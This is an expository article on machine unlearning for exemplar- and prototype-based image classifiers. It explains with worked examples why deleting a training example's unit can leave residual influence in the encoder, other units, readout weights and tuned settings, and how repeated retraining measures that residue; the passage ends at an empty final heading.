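# What remains of a training example after its exemplar or prototype unit is deleted from a neural classifier

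## What are exemplar and prototype units, and what is unlearning?

Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to sort photographs of skin lesions by diagnosis, and a patient whose photograph was in the training data later withdraws her consent. The hospital can easily erase the file, but this doesn't change the network's internal numbers, which the photograph helped to set. Machine unlearning is research on how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model after training. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) names clinical studies as a setting where such requests are foreseeable, and one of its test sets is DermaMNIST, a collection of 10,015 skin images in seven disease classes.

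Most neural classifiers have no component that corresponds to a single training example, but some classify a new image by comparing it with stored training examples or learned typical cases. An operator can delete any of these entries individually. An exemplar unit is an entry that stands for one training example, while a prototype unit stands for several examples or part of one. Deleting a unit ends its own contribution to decisions, but the training examples behind it may also have shaped the rest of the network.

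### From image to vote

An image first passes through the feature extractor, also called the encoder: a stack of layers that turns the picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector. A good encoder gives similar lesions similar vectors. The units are vectors in the same space. A similarity function compares the image's vector with each unit and yields a number that grows as the two come closer. Finally the classifier adds up these numbers class by class, with a weight on each, and outputs the class with the highest total:

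$$s_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{cj}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(f(x), u_j\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input image, $f$ is the feature extractor, and $f(x)$ is the feature vector. There are $m$ units, $u_j$ is the vector of unit $j$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity function. The weight of unit $j$ for class $c$ is $w_{cj}$, and the score of class $c$ is $s_c(x)$. An exemplar unit usually has weight 1 for its own label and 0 for all other labels.

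Unit $j$'s term in the sum is its direct vote. Deleting the unit removes this term for every possible input but does not change $f$ or the other units' vectors.

### A stored training example

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, built a classifier whose units are training examples. They ran a pretrained encoder over the 1.28 million labelled photographs in the ImageNet training set and stored each photograph's feature vector and label, but not the photograph itself. To classify a new image, the program finds the $k$ nearest stored vectors by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, and takes a vote among their labels.

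Geirhos and colleagues compared four rules for weighting each neighbour's vote. The first counts every neighbour equally. The second makes the weight fall exponentially with distance, and the third uses a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The fourth, their own, uses only the order of the neighbours and gives each the weight $1/(2+\text{rank})$. With equal weights, accuracy fell as the number of neighbours grew, because distant neighbours counted for too much. With the rank rule, accuracy rose and then levelled off, reaching at most 83.6% on ImageNet's validation images.

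Deleting an exemplar unit removes one vector and its label, but it can also change the weights of the remaining neighbours, because the rank rule weights each neighbour by how many others are nearer. Suppose an image's four nearest neighbours are, in order, the melanoma photograph to be deleted, two harmless moles and a second melanoma. Their weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, so melanoma wins by 0.70 to 0.58. After the deletion, the other three move up one rank and a new neighbour takes fourth place. Even if the new neighbour is also a melanoma, the harmless moles now win by 0.83 to 0.45.

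Geirhos and colleagues describe forgetting in their system as complete. The claim looks right for the case they have in mind, in which they added photographs to the memory after the encoder's training had ended and then removed them. But they say unlearning "remains challenging" if the encoder itself trained on the data.

### The mean of a class

A memory with a million entries is bulky, and with only a few examples per class it can also be erratic. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, replaced the stored examples of each class with their average:

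$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in S_k} f(x_i)$$

$S_k$ is the set of labelled examples of class $k$, and $|S_k|$ is its size. The probability of class $k$ for a new image $x$ is proportional to $\exp(-d(f(x), c_k))$, where $d$ is the squared distance between the image's vector $f(x)$ and the class mean $c_k$. In the vote formula, each class has one prototype unit with weight 1.

Deleting that whole unit would delete the diagnosis. What an operator can do is take one photograph out of the average. Dukler, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, give the formula for a class with $N$ examples:

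$$c_k' = \frac{N c_k - f(x_i)}{N-1}$$

Removing the example shifts the class mean by $c_k' - c_k = (c_k - f(x_i))/(N-1)$. In a class of 100 photographs, the mean moves directly away from the withdrawn one by 1/99 of the distance between them. If the class has only one example, the mean is that example, so the prototype unit is effectively an exemplar unit, and removing it does remove the class. The subtraction also needs $f(x_i)$, so the hospital must have kept the feature vector or must run the photograph through the encoder again.

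Dukler and colleagues compute their means over a frozen encoder, one whose weights no longer change. Snell and colleagues train their encoder in rounds. In each round they draw some classes at random, compute class means from a few examples, and adjust the encoder so that other examples of those classes land nearer to the right mean. In one test they trained on 64 classes and measured accuracy on 20 different ones, so the photographs averaged into the test means had not been used to train the encoder. If a hospital uses the same photographs to train the encoder and compute the means, subtracting a withdrawn photograph corrects the mean but does not remove the photograph's effect on the encoder.

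### A learned prototype tied to an image patch

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) compares parts of images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed it in *This Looks Like That* so that a person could follow how it classifies an image, and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. Its accuracy there was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same network without prototypes.

The encoder comes from a standard image network that had already trained on ImageNet, with two small layers added. Its output for one photograph is a grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. A prototype unit is a vector of the same length, between 128 and 512 numbers. Each species gets ten of them, which makes 2,000 in all. For prototype $p_j$ the similarity is

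$$\max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 patches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The score is high if any patch, anywhere in the picture, lies close to the prototype. On a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, for instance, one prototype of that species matched the head with a score of 6.499 and another matched the wing with 4.392. The last layer multiplies such scores by their weights and adds them up for each species.

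Training has three stages, which can repeat:

1. The encoder and the prototypes train together, while the weights of the last layer stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between it and every other class. Besides penalizing wrong answers, the training objective rewards images that have a patch near some prototype of their own class, and patches that keep away from the prototypes of other classes.
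2. Each prototype jumps to the nearest patch vector found in any training image of its class. This step, projection, is what makes it possible to display a prototype as a piece of a real photograph.
3. The last layer trains alone, with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero.

Deleting a ProtoPNet unit removes one vector and the 200 weights that connect it to the species. If the head prototype is deleted, the woodpecker class's score on the photograph above falls by 6.499 times the unit's weight for that class. Chen and colleagues also prune prototypes that turn out to match background, but they do this for quality, not privacy.

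Deleting a prototype corresponds only loosely to removing the training photograph whose patch its vector equals. The whole training set determined the prototype's position before projection, which then replaced its vector with the nearest patch. One photograph may supply several prototypes, and many supply none, because 2,000 prototypes can come from at most 2,000 photographs. The photographs that supply none have no unit to delete, but they also trained the encoder.

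### How one photograph changes the shared weights

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and gradient training sets them through many small changes. At each step, the program draws a batch of training images, say 32, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss on the batch, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

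All images pass through the same weights, so a correction that improves the output for the patient's photograph also slightly shifts the feature vectors of everyone else's. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that each update also starts from the weights left by earlier ones, and so depends implicitly on every image used before it. With 10,000 photographs, batches of 32 and 100 passes through the data, training takes about 31,300 updates. The patient's photograph enters 100 of them directly. Nearly all of the other 31,200 come after its first appearance, so they start from weights it has already affected and would have been different without it. Subtracting the 100 direct corrections at the end therefore wouldn't remove the photograph's influence.

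Deleting the unit leaves part of the photograph's influence in the shared layers and in the positions of the other units, but only if the encoder was trained on the photograph.

### The vocabulary of unlearning

The word "unlearning" goes back to Cao and Yang in 2015, who wanted systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) sets out the terms now in common use. The forget set contains the training examples to be unlearned, here one photograph, and the retain set contains all the others.

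The deletion-only model is the trained network after an operator has removed the forget set's units and changed nothing else. The retrained reference is a network of the same design, trained from scratch on the retain set alone. It shows what the hospital would have had if the patient had never taken part. Residual influence is what deletion leaves behind, measured as the difference in behaviour between the two networks beyond the variation between training runs.

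That last condition is necessary because training is partly random. The starting weights and the order of the batches differ from run to run, so two networks trained on identical data can have different weights. A raw difference between the deletion-only model and one retrained network may therefore reflect only this randomness. Another reason the comparison has to concern behaviour is that a retrained ProtoPNet would have its own 2,000 prototypes in its own feature space, and these would not match the old ones unit by unit.

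Successful unlearning also doesn't require the network to misclassify the withdrawn photograph. When Laguna and colleagues retrained an ordinary image network on DermaMNIST without a random tenth of the training images, it still labelled about 75% of the missing images correctly, close to its 76% on test images, because it had learned from other patients what such lesions look like. Unlearning aims to remove only the effect of training on that particular photograph. Triantafillou and colleagues would call this "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept, such as melanoma, but most of the literature uses "unlearning" for both.

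Exact unlearning produces a model from the same distribution as retraining without the deleted example, so over many runs the same weights would appear with the same probabilities. Retraining from scratch achieves this by definition, but it requires a full training run. Approximate unlearning produces a model that is close to the retrained one, and the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) allows the closeness to be in the weights or only in behaviour. Whether a model is close enough depends on the measure, so the definition in *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the term "unlearning", requires an explicit distance and a tolerance. Deleting an exemplar unit is exact if the encoder beneath it never trained on the example, because retraining would rebuild the same memory without that entry. If the encoder did train on the example, the deletion is at best approximate, and its closeness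 to retraining has to be measured.

One common test is membership inference, an attack that predicts from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Researchers often report its success as an attack AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

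## What remains in the network after the unit is deleted?

When the hospital deletes the unit for the withdrawn photograph, every other number in the classifier stays the same. The photograph may have influenced those numbers in three ways. It may have changed the encoder's weights. It may have moved other units, either during training or because a program averaged it into them. And it may have affected the readout, meaning the weights that turn similarities into class scores and the settings that engineers tuned on the data, such as how many neighbours vote.

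### Splitting the change in two

For an input $x$, let $F(x)$ be the output of the full model, $D(x)$ that of the deletion-only model and $R(x)$ that of the retrained reference. Then

$$R(x)-F(x) = \big[D(x)-F(x)\big] + \big[R(x)-D(x)\big]$$

$D-F$ is the effect of removing the vote, and $R-D$, beyond the variation between training runs, is the residual influence.

A small invented example without randomness shows both parts. The three training examples, written as (input $x$, numerical label $y$), are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 0). The encoder computes $z = wx$, and training chooses the single weight $w$ by a least-squares fit of $z$ to $y$. The memory stores $z$ and $y$ for each example. The output for a new input is the average of the stored labels, each weighted by $\exp(-(\text{difference in } z)^2)$.

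Least squares gives $w = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 5/14 \approx 0.357$ with all three examples and $w = 5/5 = 1$ without the third. The example (3, 0) therefore shrinks the whole feature axis, so stored points that would otherwise lie 1 apart lie only 0.357 apart.

At $x = 2$ the second exemplar is at distance zero and has weight 1, while the other two have weight $\exp(-0.128) = 0.880$. The three outputs are:

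- full model: $(0.880 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 + 0.880 \times 0)/2.760 = 1.043$
- deletion-only model: $2.880/1.880 = 1.532$
- retrained reference, where the first exemplar has weight $\exp(-1) = 0.368$: $2.368/1.368 = 1.731$

Retraining changes the output by 0.688. Deletion alone changes it by 0.488, about 71% of that, leaving a difference of 0.199, or 29%. The third exemplar no longer contributes to the output, but the other two are still as close together as they were after training with it, so the first exemplar, whose label is 1, lowers the output too much.

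These percentages hold only at $x = 2$. At $x = 3$, the deleted example's own input, deletion achieves 64% of the change. At $x = 1$, deletion overshoots, moving the output from 1.113 to 1.468, whereas retraining gives 1.269. At $x = 1.5$, the deletion-only model and the retrained reference both give exactly 1.5, although one model's encoder weight is 2.8 times the other's, so a test at that input alone would detect no residual influence.

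### Why the order matters

It is tempting to conclude that 29% of the example's influence at $x = 2$ passed through the encoder. But that figure depends on changing the encoder last. There are four combinations of encoder and memory:

| | Third exemplar stored | Third exemplar deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder fitted to all three examples | 1.043 | 1.532 |
| Encoder fitted to the first two | 1.364 | 1.731 |

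If the encoder changes first, the output rises by 0.321, and the deletion then adds 0.367. By this count the encoder accounts for 47% of the change. The two counts disagree because how much the third exemplar's vote counts depends on the encoder. At $x = 2$, that exemplar has 32% of the total weight with the shrunken feature axis but only 21% with the retrained encoder. Averaging the two orders would credit the encoder with 0.260, but using the average is a convention.

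The residual after deletion needs no such convention because it is the difference between the outputs of two complete models, one that the hospital already has and one that it could train. This difference is the same whatever path leads from one model to the other, but it shouldn't be read as the share of the influence that passed through the encoder.

### An exact formula for the removed vote

Wang and Sabuncu (2022), in *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, studied image classifiers that work much like the three-point example. The name comes from two statisticians who published the method of predicting by a weighted average of stored labels in 1964. Here each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the average is a list of class probabilities. If stored example $i$ has label $y_i$ and share $a_i$ of the total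 weight, the output after its deletion is

$$D(x) = \frac{F(x) - a_i\,y_i}{1 - a_i}$$

In the three-point example, $a_i$ is 0.319 and $y_i$ is 0, and $1.043/0.681$ gives 1.532 again. We divide because the remaining weights must sum to one.

Wang and Sabuncu call the resulting change in the loss on an image the "support influence" of the stored example. They contrast it with the influence function that Koh and Liang proposed for neural networks in 2017. That function estimates how the loss on a test image would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. It does this by estimating the change in the network's parameters, and it assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Support influence is exact and takes little computation, but it measures only the effect of removing the example's vote. An exemplar far from a given image has a support influence near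 zero on that image, but may still have helped train the encoder that processes it.

In this classifier, deleting a photograph from the final memory does not undo its effect on the encoder's weights. For each update, the training program draws some images to classify and a random support set, the stored examples that vote, from the same training data. A photograph therefore affects the weights through errors in its own classification and through errors on other images when it is in the support set.

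### Correcting a class mean

When the hospital subtracts a photograph $x$ from a class mean of $N$ examples, it gets the correct mean of the remaining feature vectors as the present encoder $f$ computes them. Retraining would produce a different encoder, $f'$, and with it the mean of $f'(x_j)$ over the other examples $x_j$. The gap between the retrained mean and the corrected one is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j}\big(f'(x_j) - f(x_j)\big)$$

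which is the average shift of the other examples' feature vectors. If $f$ never learned from $x$, as with the frozen encoder of Dukler and colleagues, then $f' = f$, the gap is zero and the subtraction is exact.

If $f$ learned from $x$, the problem remains even in a large class. The photograph's own term in the mean shrinks as $N$ grows, but the gap is an average over the other photographs and need not shrink, though one photograph probably moves the encoder less in a large training set. The subtraction also corrects the mean of only one diagnosis, while a change in the encoder shifts the means of all of them.

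In the three-point example, suppose the program averages its three stored vectors into one prototype, at $z = 0.714$. Subtracting the third vector moves the prototype to 0.536, which is where the encoder places the input 1.5. A retrained model would also place its prototype at the input 1.5, so the two prototypes correspond to the same input. But the similarity of $x = 2$ to the prototype is 0.969 in the corrected model and 0.779 in the retrained one, because the corrected model keeps the old encoder and its shrunken scale.

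### Clusters that change their members

With class means, the labels determine which examples belong to which unit. In k-means clustering, the data determine this too. The algorithm starts with $k$ centres, called centroids. It assigns each point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps. Wang and Sabuncu compress the memory by running k-means on the feature vectors within each class and keeping only the centroids as units.

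With $k = 2$, the best division of the points 0, 4, 5 and 11 is {0, 4, 5} and {11}, with centroids at 3 and 11. The unit at 11 represents only one example, but deleting it does not remove all of that example's influence, even though this model has no encoder. Deletion leaves one unit at 3, whereas retraining on 0, 4 and 5 gives two units, at 0 and 4.5. The point at 11 had taken up one of the two centroids, which forced the other three points to share the second.

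Subtraction works for the other three points. Removing 0 moves the centroid from 3 to 4.5, and retraining on 4, 5 and 11 gives exactly 4.5 and 11. Subtraction is also exact for 4 and 5. The method is exact only as long as the deletion doesn't change how the remaining points divide into clusters, so an engineer who tested it on just these three points would wrongly conclude that it is always exact.

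In *Making AI Forget You* (2019), Ginart, Guan and colleagues treat the centroids as the model and propose two versions of k-means that achieve exact unlearning without a full retraining for every request.

One version rounds the centroids to a randomly shifted grid at every iteration and saves the intermediate results. When a deletion request arrives, the program checks whether any rounded centroid at any iteration would have been different without the point. If so, it retrains from scratch; otherwise it keeps the centroids and only updates its records. It has to check the whole history because a point can affect early assignments, and all later ones depend on those. For the same reason, it always retrains if the point was one of the randomly chosen starting centroids. The usual procedure for choosing starting centroids favours points that lie far apart, and in the example above it would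 pick 11 about 77% of the time.

The other version randomly splits the data into groups, clusters each group separately, and then clusters the resulting centroids. Deleting a point requires redoing only the clustering of its own group and the final clustering of centroids.

Ginart and colleagues sent 1,000 deletion requests to each version on six datasets and compared the running time with retraining after every request. The rounding version was 2.2 to 584 times faster, and the splitting version was 13 to 71 times faster. Both produced looser clusters than ordinary k-means, with a sum of squared distances 1.4% to 15.8% higher for rounding and 0.3% to 43.9% higher for splitting. The speedup from rounding was smallest on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 numbers per image, and the bound that Ginart and colleagues prove on its deletion time also rises steeply with the number of dimensions.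 Feature vectors in neural classifiers often have hundreds of dimensions, so the MNIST figure is probably more representative of them.

The guarantee covers the clustering step for fixed inputs. If the inputs are feature vectors from an encoder that trained on the deleted point, the algorithm removes the point exactly from the clustering but not from the encoder, so the remaining vectors still depend on it.

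Wang and Sabuncu also tested a memory that stores the real training example closest to each centroid. With one unit per class, a DenseNet-121 encoder misclassified 43.7% of test images of 200 bird species, compared with 43.2% when the memory held the centroids and 43.3% when it held the entire training set. Each unit looks like an ordinary exemplar unit, but every example in the class helped determine which one was stored. Deleting the unit leaves the class with none, whereas retraining without that photograph would have selected another.

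### How one image moves several ProtoPNet prototypes

ProtoPNet also ties its prototypes to the nearest real patches, but only after gradient training has moved the prototypes and the encoder together. Besides the cross-entropy loss, which penalizes wrong answers, the training objective of Chen and colleagues contains a clustering cost and a separation cost:

$$\mathrm{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

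$$\mathrm{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j:\,p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z}\ \lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the class of image $i$, and $z$ runs over that image's patches.

Suppose the withdrawn photograph shows a melanoma. The clustering cost pulls together the closest pair of a patch from the photograph and a melanoma prototype. The separation cost pushes apart the closest pair of a patch and a prototype for any other diagnosis, such as a harmless mole. These two terms therefore move two prototypes each time the program uses the photograph. The two may differ on the next pass, because the prototypes and the network's representation of the patches will have shifted slightly.

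The cross-entropy loss acts on all the other prototypes. With the last-layer weights fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the rest, the slope of this loss with respect to a prototype's similarity score is $1.5\,(\pi_c - t_c)$. The term $\pi_c$ is the probability that the network gives to the prototype's class, and $t_c$ is 1 if that is the photograph's true class and 0 otherwise. Each update therefore tends to raise the melanoma photograph's similarity to every melanoma prototype and to lower its similarity to each other prototype in proportion to the probability that the network wrongly gives to that prototype's class. The photograph moves the mole prototypes noticeably if the network gives a high probability to mole, but it moves almost nothing if the network already gives nearly all the probability to melanoma.

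If the photograph has the nearest patch for three melanoma prototypes at the projection step, all three become patches of it. For the mole prototypes that it only pushed aside, projection works rather like the grid of Ginart and colleagues. If the push was small and the same patch is still the nearest, the prototype ends up on that patch with or without the photograph. But if the push was large enough to make a different patch the nearest, the prototype moves to a patch of another image. In either case, the patch's vector is computed by an encoder that was trained on the photograph.

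If the operator deletes every prototype whose vector came from the photograph, the melanoma class has seven prototypes instead of ten, and the mole prototypes keep their trained positions. Retraining without the photograph would have produced ten melanoma prototypes from other patients' images.

Laguna and colleagues block some of this movement. They give each training image its own learned vector, which enters the network together with the image's patches. During training, the network sometimes receives the vectors of similar images instead. In those steps the program sets the gradient for the borrowed vectors to zero, so an error on one image cannot directly adjust another image's vector. The shared layers still learn from every image, though, and they describe the separation as "an architectural inductive bias rather than a strict formal guarantee".

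### Readout weights

In the last layer of a ProtoPNet, the weight of each prototype depends on which other prototypes are available. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets a user remove prototypes from a trained network and recomputes the remaining weights within seconds. The tool leaves the encoder and the prototypes unchanged and looks for a last layer that performs nearly as well on the training data as the best one. In one example, removing prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415, although the two were fairly different. Deleting 414 without recomputing the weights would have left 415 at its old weight.

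The last-layer weights that remain after deletion can lower accuracy if they are not retrained. Donnelly and colleagues trained a bird classifier on images in which each of the first 100 species carried a square of its own colour. They then asked 31 people to remove the prototypes that responded to the squares, and these people removed 81 on average. Setting those prototypes' weights to zero lowered validation accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. When the last layer was also retrained, the drop was only 0.6 points, so most of it came from last-layer weights that no longer suited the remaining prototypes.

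A new last layer can't always compensate for a deleted prototype. In a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes, the same researchers removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Their tool warned against removing a tenth. When they removed it anyway and repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%. Full retraining might have placed a new prototype where the tenth had been, but a new last layer can only reweight the prototypes that remain.

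Donnelly and colleagues wanted to repair faulty reasoning, so they measured accuracy and did not compare the result with a network that had never trained on the images behind the removed prototypes. To use such a refit for unlearning, the hospital would have to leave the withdrawn photograph out of the refit data, or the last layer would learn from it again. It would also have to fix the weights of deleted prototypes at exactly zero. One method that Donnelly and colleagues used for comparison only penalized those weights, and the supposedly removed prototypes still contributed to the output.

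With those precautions, the refit removes the information stored in the old readout weights. When the encoder and prototypes are fixed, fitting the last layer is a convex problem, so the fit can reach the optimum for the retain set from any starting weights. But that optimum still depends on similarity scores that the photograph helped to shape.

### Settings chosen with the example present

A memory that takes a plain vote among neighbours has no readout weights to refit, but someone still has to choose the number of neighbours. Chen and colleagues similarly chose the length of ProtoPNet's prototype vectors by cross-validation, testing each option on held-out parts of the training data.

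Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, showed that the choice of a training setting can reveal what was in the data. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes, on 40 random points. One setting controls the penalty for points on the wrong side of the boundary. On the original data, raising this setting only lowered accuracy. After they added eight outliers to one class, accuracy peaked at a value of about 8. Anyone who knew the chosen value could infer whether the outliers had been in the training data.

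Papernot and Steinke deliberately constructed this case, and they call settings a narrow channel for private information. The eight outliers all lay at the same spot and made up a sixth of the data. One photograph among 10,000 will rarely change which of three vector lengths is chosen.

When the deleted example does change a tuned setting, the effect can be as large as that of a change in the encoder. In the three-point example, the encoder can be fixed at $z = x$ and the squared difference divided by a setting $\tau$ before the exponential is taken. With $\tau = 7.84$, the model gives exactly the same outputs as it does with the encoder at $w = 5/14$, and with $\tau = 1$, the same outputs as with the retrained encoder. If tuning had picked 7.84 with the third example present and 1 without it, deleting the exemplar would leave the same residual of 0.199 at $x = 2$, even though no trained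 weight depended on the deleted example.

If the engineers retrain with the old settings, both models share them, so comparing the models won't reveal any influence the deleted example had through those settings. The definition used by Ginart and colleagues compares the result of a deletion with the result of running the same learning algorithm on the remaining data, so it covers the settings only if tuning is part of the algorithm. Including tuning would require the hospital to repeat the whole search for settings, with a training run for every candidate.

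## How can retraining measure what remains?

In the three-point example, one line of arithmetic gives the retrained encoder. A hospital would have to train a new network, and the result would differ from run to run, so it must separate the withdrawn photograph's effect from random variation between runs.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Train the classifier on all the data and record the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the batches.
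2. Delete the photograph's unit, or correct its class mean, by a rule chosen in advance.
3. Train the same architecture from scratch on the retain set, with the same settings, and build its units from the retain set too.
4. Run both models on the same images and record how their behaviour differs.
5. Repeat all of this with other seeds.

Step 5 multiplies the computation required, but a single pair of runs can easily mislead. Suppose the deletion-only model labels the withdrawn photograph correctly in 90% of training runs and the retrained reference does so in 75%. If the hospital trains one of each, there is a 70% chance that both are right or both are wrong, which looks like no residual influence. There is also a 7.5% chance that only the retrained model is right, which reverses the true difference. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so the true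 gap of 0.15 would usually be detectable.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat the model from each training run as one draw from a probability distribution. An example's influence is then the difference between the distributions produced by training with and without it, which need not be a difference in the average. In a small regression task, removing one training point barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

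The repeated runs also provide a noise floor. The hospital can split its retrained models into two groups and compare them using the same measure as before. Neither group trained on the photograph, so any difference between them is due to chance. A difference between the deletion-only and retrained models counts as residual influence only if it clearly exceeds this floor.

The comparison, averaged over many seeds, describes the training procedure rather than the one model the hospital uses. The hospital can still check where its model falls among the retrained ones. Suppose the melanoma score on the withdrawn photograph exceeds the highest other score by an average of 1.2 across 100 retrained models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If this margin is 2.6 in the hospital's model after the deletion, it is 2.8 standard deviations above the average. If the margins follow a normal curve, a deviation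 this large occurs by chance about once in 200 runs.

### Memorization and influence as differences in probability

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured such differences for every example in several image datasets. Let $S$ be the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, and $h$ a network from one random training run. The memorization score of example $i$, with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

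$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow S}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big] - \Pr_{h\leftarrow S^{\setminus i}}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

A score near 0 means that the network would usually have labelled the image just as well without training on it. A score near 1 means that it gets the label right only after training on it. The influence of example $i$ on another image $x$ with label $y$ has the same form:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i,x) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow S}\big[h(x)=y\big] - \Pr_{h\leftarrow S^{\setminus i}}\big[h(x)=y\big]$$

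Memorization is therefore an example's influence on itself. Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of ImageNet's training images have a memorization score of at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

In ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the probability of correctly classifying a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. Of the 1,462 test images in these pairs, 1,298 appeared in only one pair. When the increase was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

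Overall accuracy is thus a poor measure of a single deletion. Feldman and Zhang trained 100 networks on all of CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, and 100 more without the training images in its high-influence pairs. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in those pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Accuracy on the full test set varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points, or 28 of the 10,000 test images. If one photograph affects only two or three test images, its effect is too small to detect against that variation. The hospital should therefore look first at the withdrawn photograph and at images that closely resemble it, such as other pictures of the same lesion.

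### One set of models for all examples

The direct method is feasible for a single withdrawn photograph if training takes little compute. With $N$ runs that include the photograph and $N$ that leave it out, the standard error of a difference in probability is at most $\sqrt{1/(2N)}$, so 200 runs of each kind keep it at or below 0.05. Measuring each of 50,000 examples this way would take 10 million runs without the example being measured, because each one needs its own 200.

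Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training $t$ networks, each on its own random subset containing 70% of the data. For any example $i$, about 70% of the networks had it in their subset and the rest did not. The estimate is the share of correct answers in the first group minus the share in the second. Every network thus contributes to the estimate for every example. For the mean squared error, Feldman and Zhang prove the bound

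$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

where $p$ is the smaller of the included and excluded shares, here 0.3. They used $t = 4000$ for CIFAR-100. The first term is $1/1200 \approx 0.00083$, the second is $1/2800 \approx 0.00036$, and the third is negligible. The sum is about 0.0012, and its square root gives a standard error of about 0.035. The bound is loose. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is at most 1/4, so with 1,200 and 2,800 independent runs the standard error is at most about 0.017.

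The estimate is an example's average influence within a random 70% of the data, which can differ from its influence within the full set. Suppose the patient gave the hospital two nearly identical photographs. Removing one might change nothing while the other is in the data, but might lower the probability of a correct answer by 0.6 when the other is absent. The second photograph is missing from 30% of the subsets, so the estimated influence of the first is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, even though deleting it from the full set has no effect. Larger subsets would reduce this bias but leave fewer networks trained without the example, so Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a compromise.

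Choosing the largest of many estimates adds another error, because some are large only by chance. CIFAR-100 has about 5 million pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class. Feldman and Zhang ran their selection twice, with 2,000 networks each time. The runs returned 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other. A hospital avoids this error in its memorization score if it names the withdrawn photograph before looking at any results. Searching thousands of test images for the largest effect would still introduce the error.

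### Deleting the unit in every model

Feldman and Zhang used ordinary networks, which have no exemplar units to delete. For a classifier with a memory, the estimator needs one more step. Each of the $t$ models stores exactly the examples in its own subset $I_k$. Let $h_k$ be model $k$, and $h_k^{-i}$ the same model after the deletion of unit $i$. The residual influence on the image $x$ is

$$\mathrm{res}(i,x) = \Pr_k\big[h_k^{-i}(x)=y \mid i\in I_k\big] - \Pr_k\big[h_k(x)=y \mid i\notin I_k\big]$$

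If the example affected nothing but its own vote, this difference is zero apart from chance. The effect of deleting the vote is

$$\Pr_k\big[h_k(x)=y \mid i\in I_k\big] - \Pr_k\big[h_k^{-i}(x)=y \mid i\in I_k\big]$$

and the two quantities add up to the ordinary estimate of influence. The additional step requires no training.

This step matters most for the memorization score. When an exemplar classifier with an intact memory classifies the photograph, it finds the photograph's own stored vector at distance zero. With four neighbours and the rank rule of Geirhos and colleagues, that entry has 39% of the total weight. A high memorization score may therefore come from the stored label alone. Only the score that remains after the deletion shows an effect on the encoder or the other units.

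The vote's effect is also easier to measure than the residual, because it compares the same models before and after deletion. If deletion changes a right answer to a wrong one in 10% of 2,800 models and never does the opposite, the standard error is about 0.006. The residual compares different models trained on different subsets, so its standard error can reach 0.017. A residual below about 0.035 would therefore be hard to tell from zero. In a search through 50,000 examples with no residual influence, about 2,300 would have estimates more than two standard errors from zero by chance.

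### Comparing outputs beyond right and wrong

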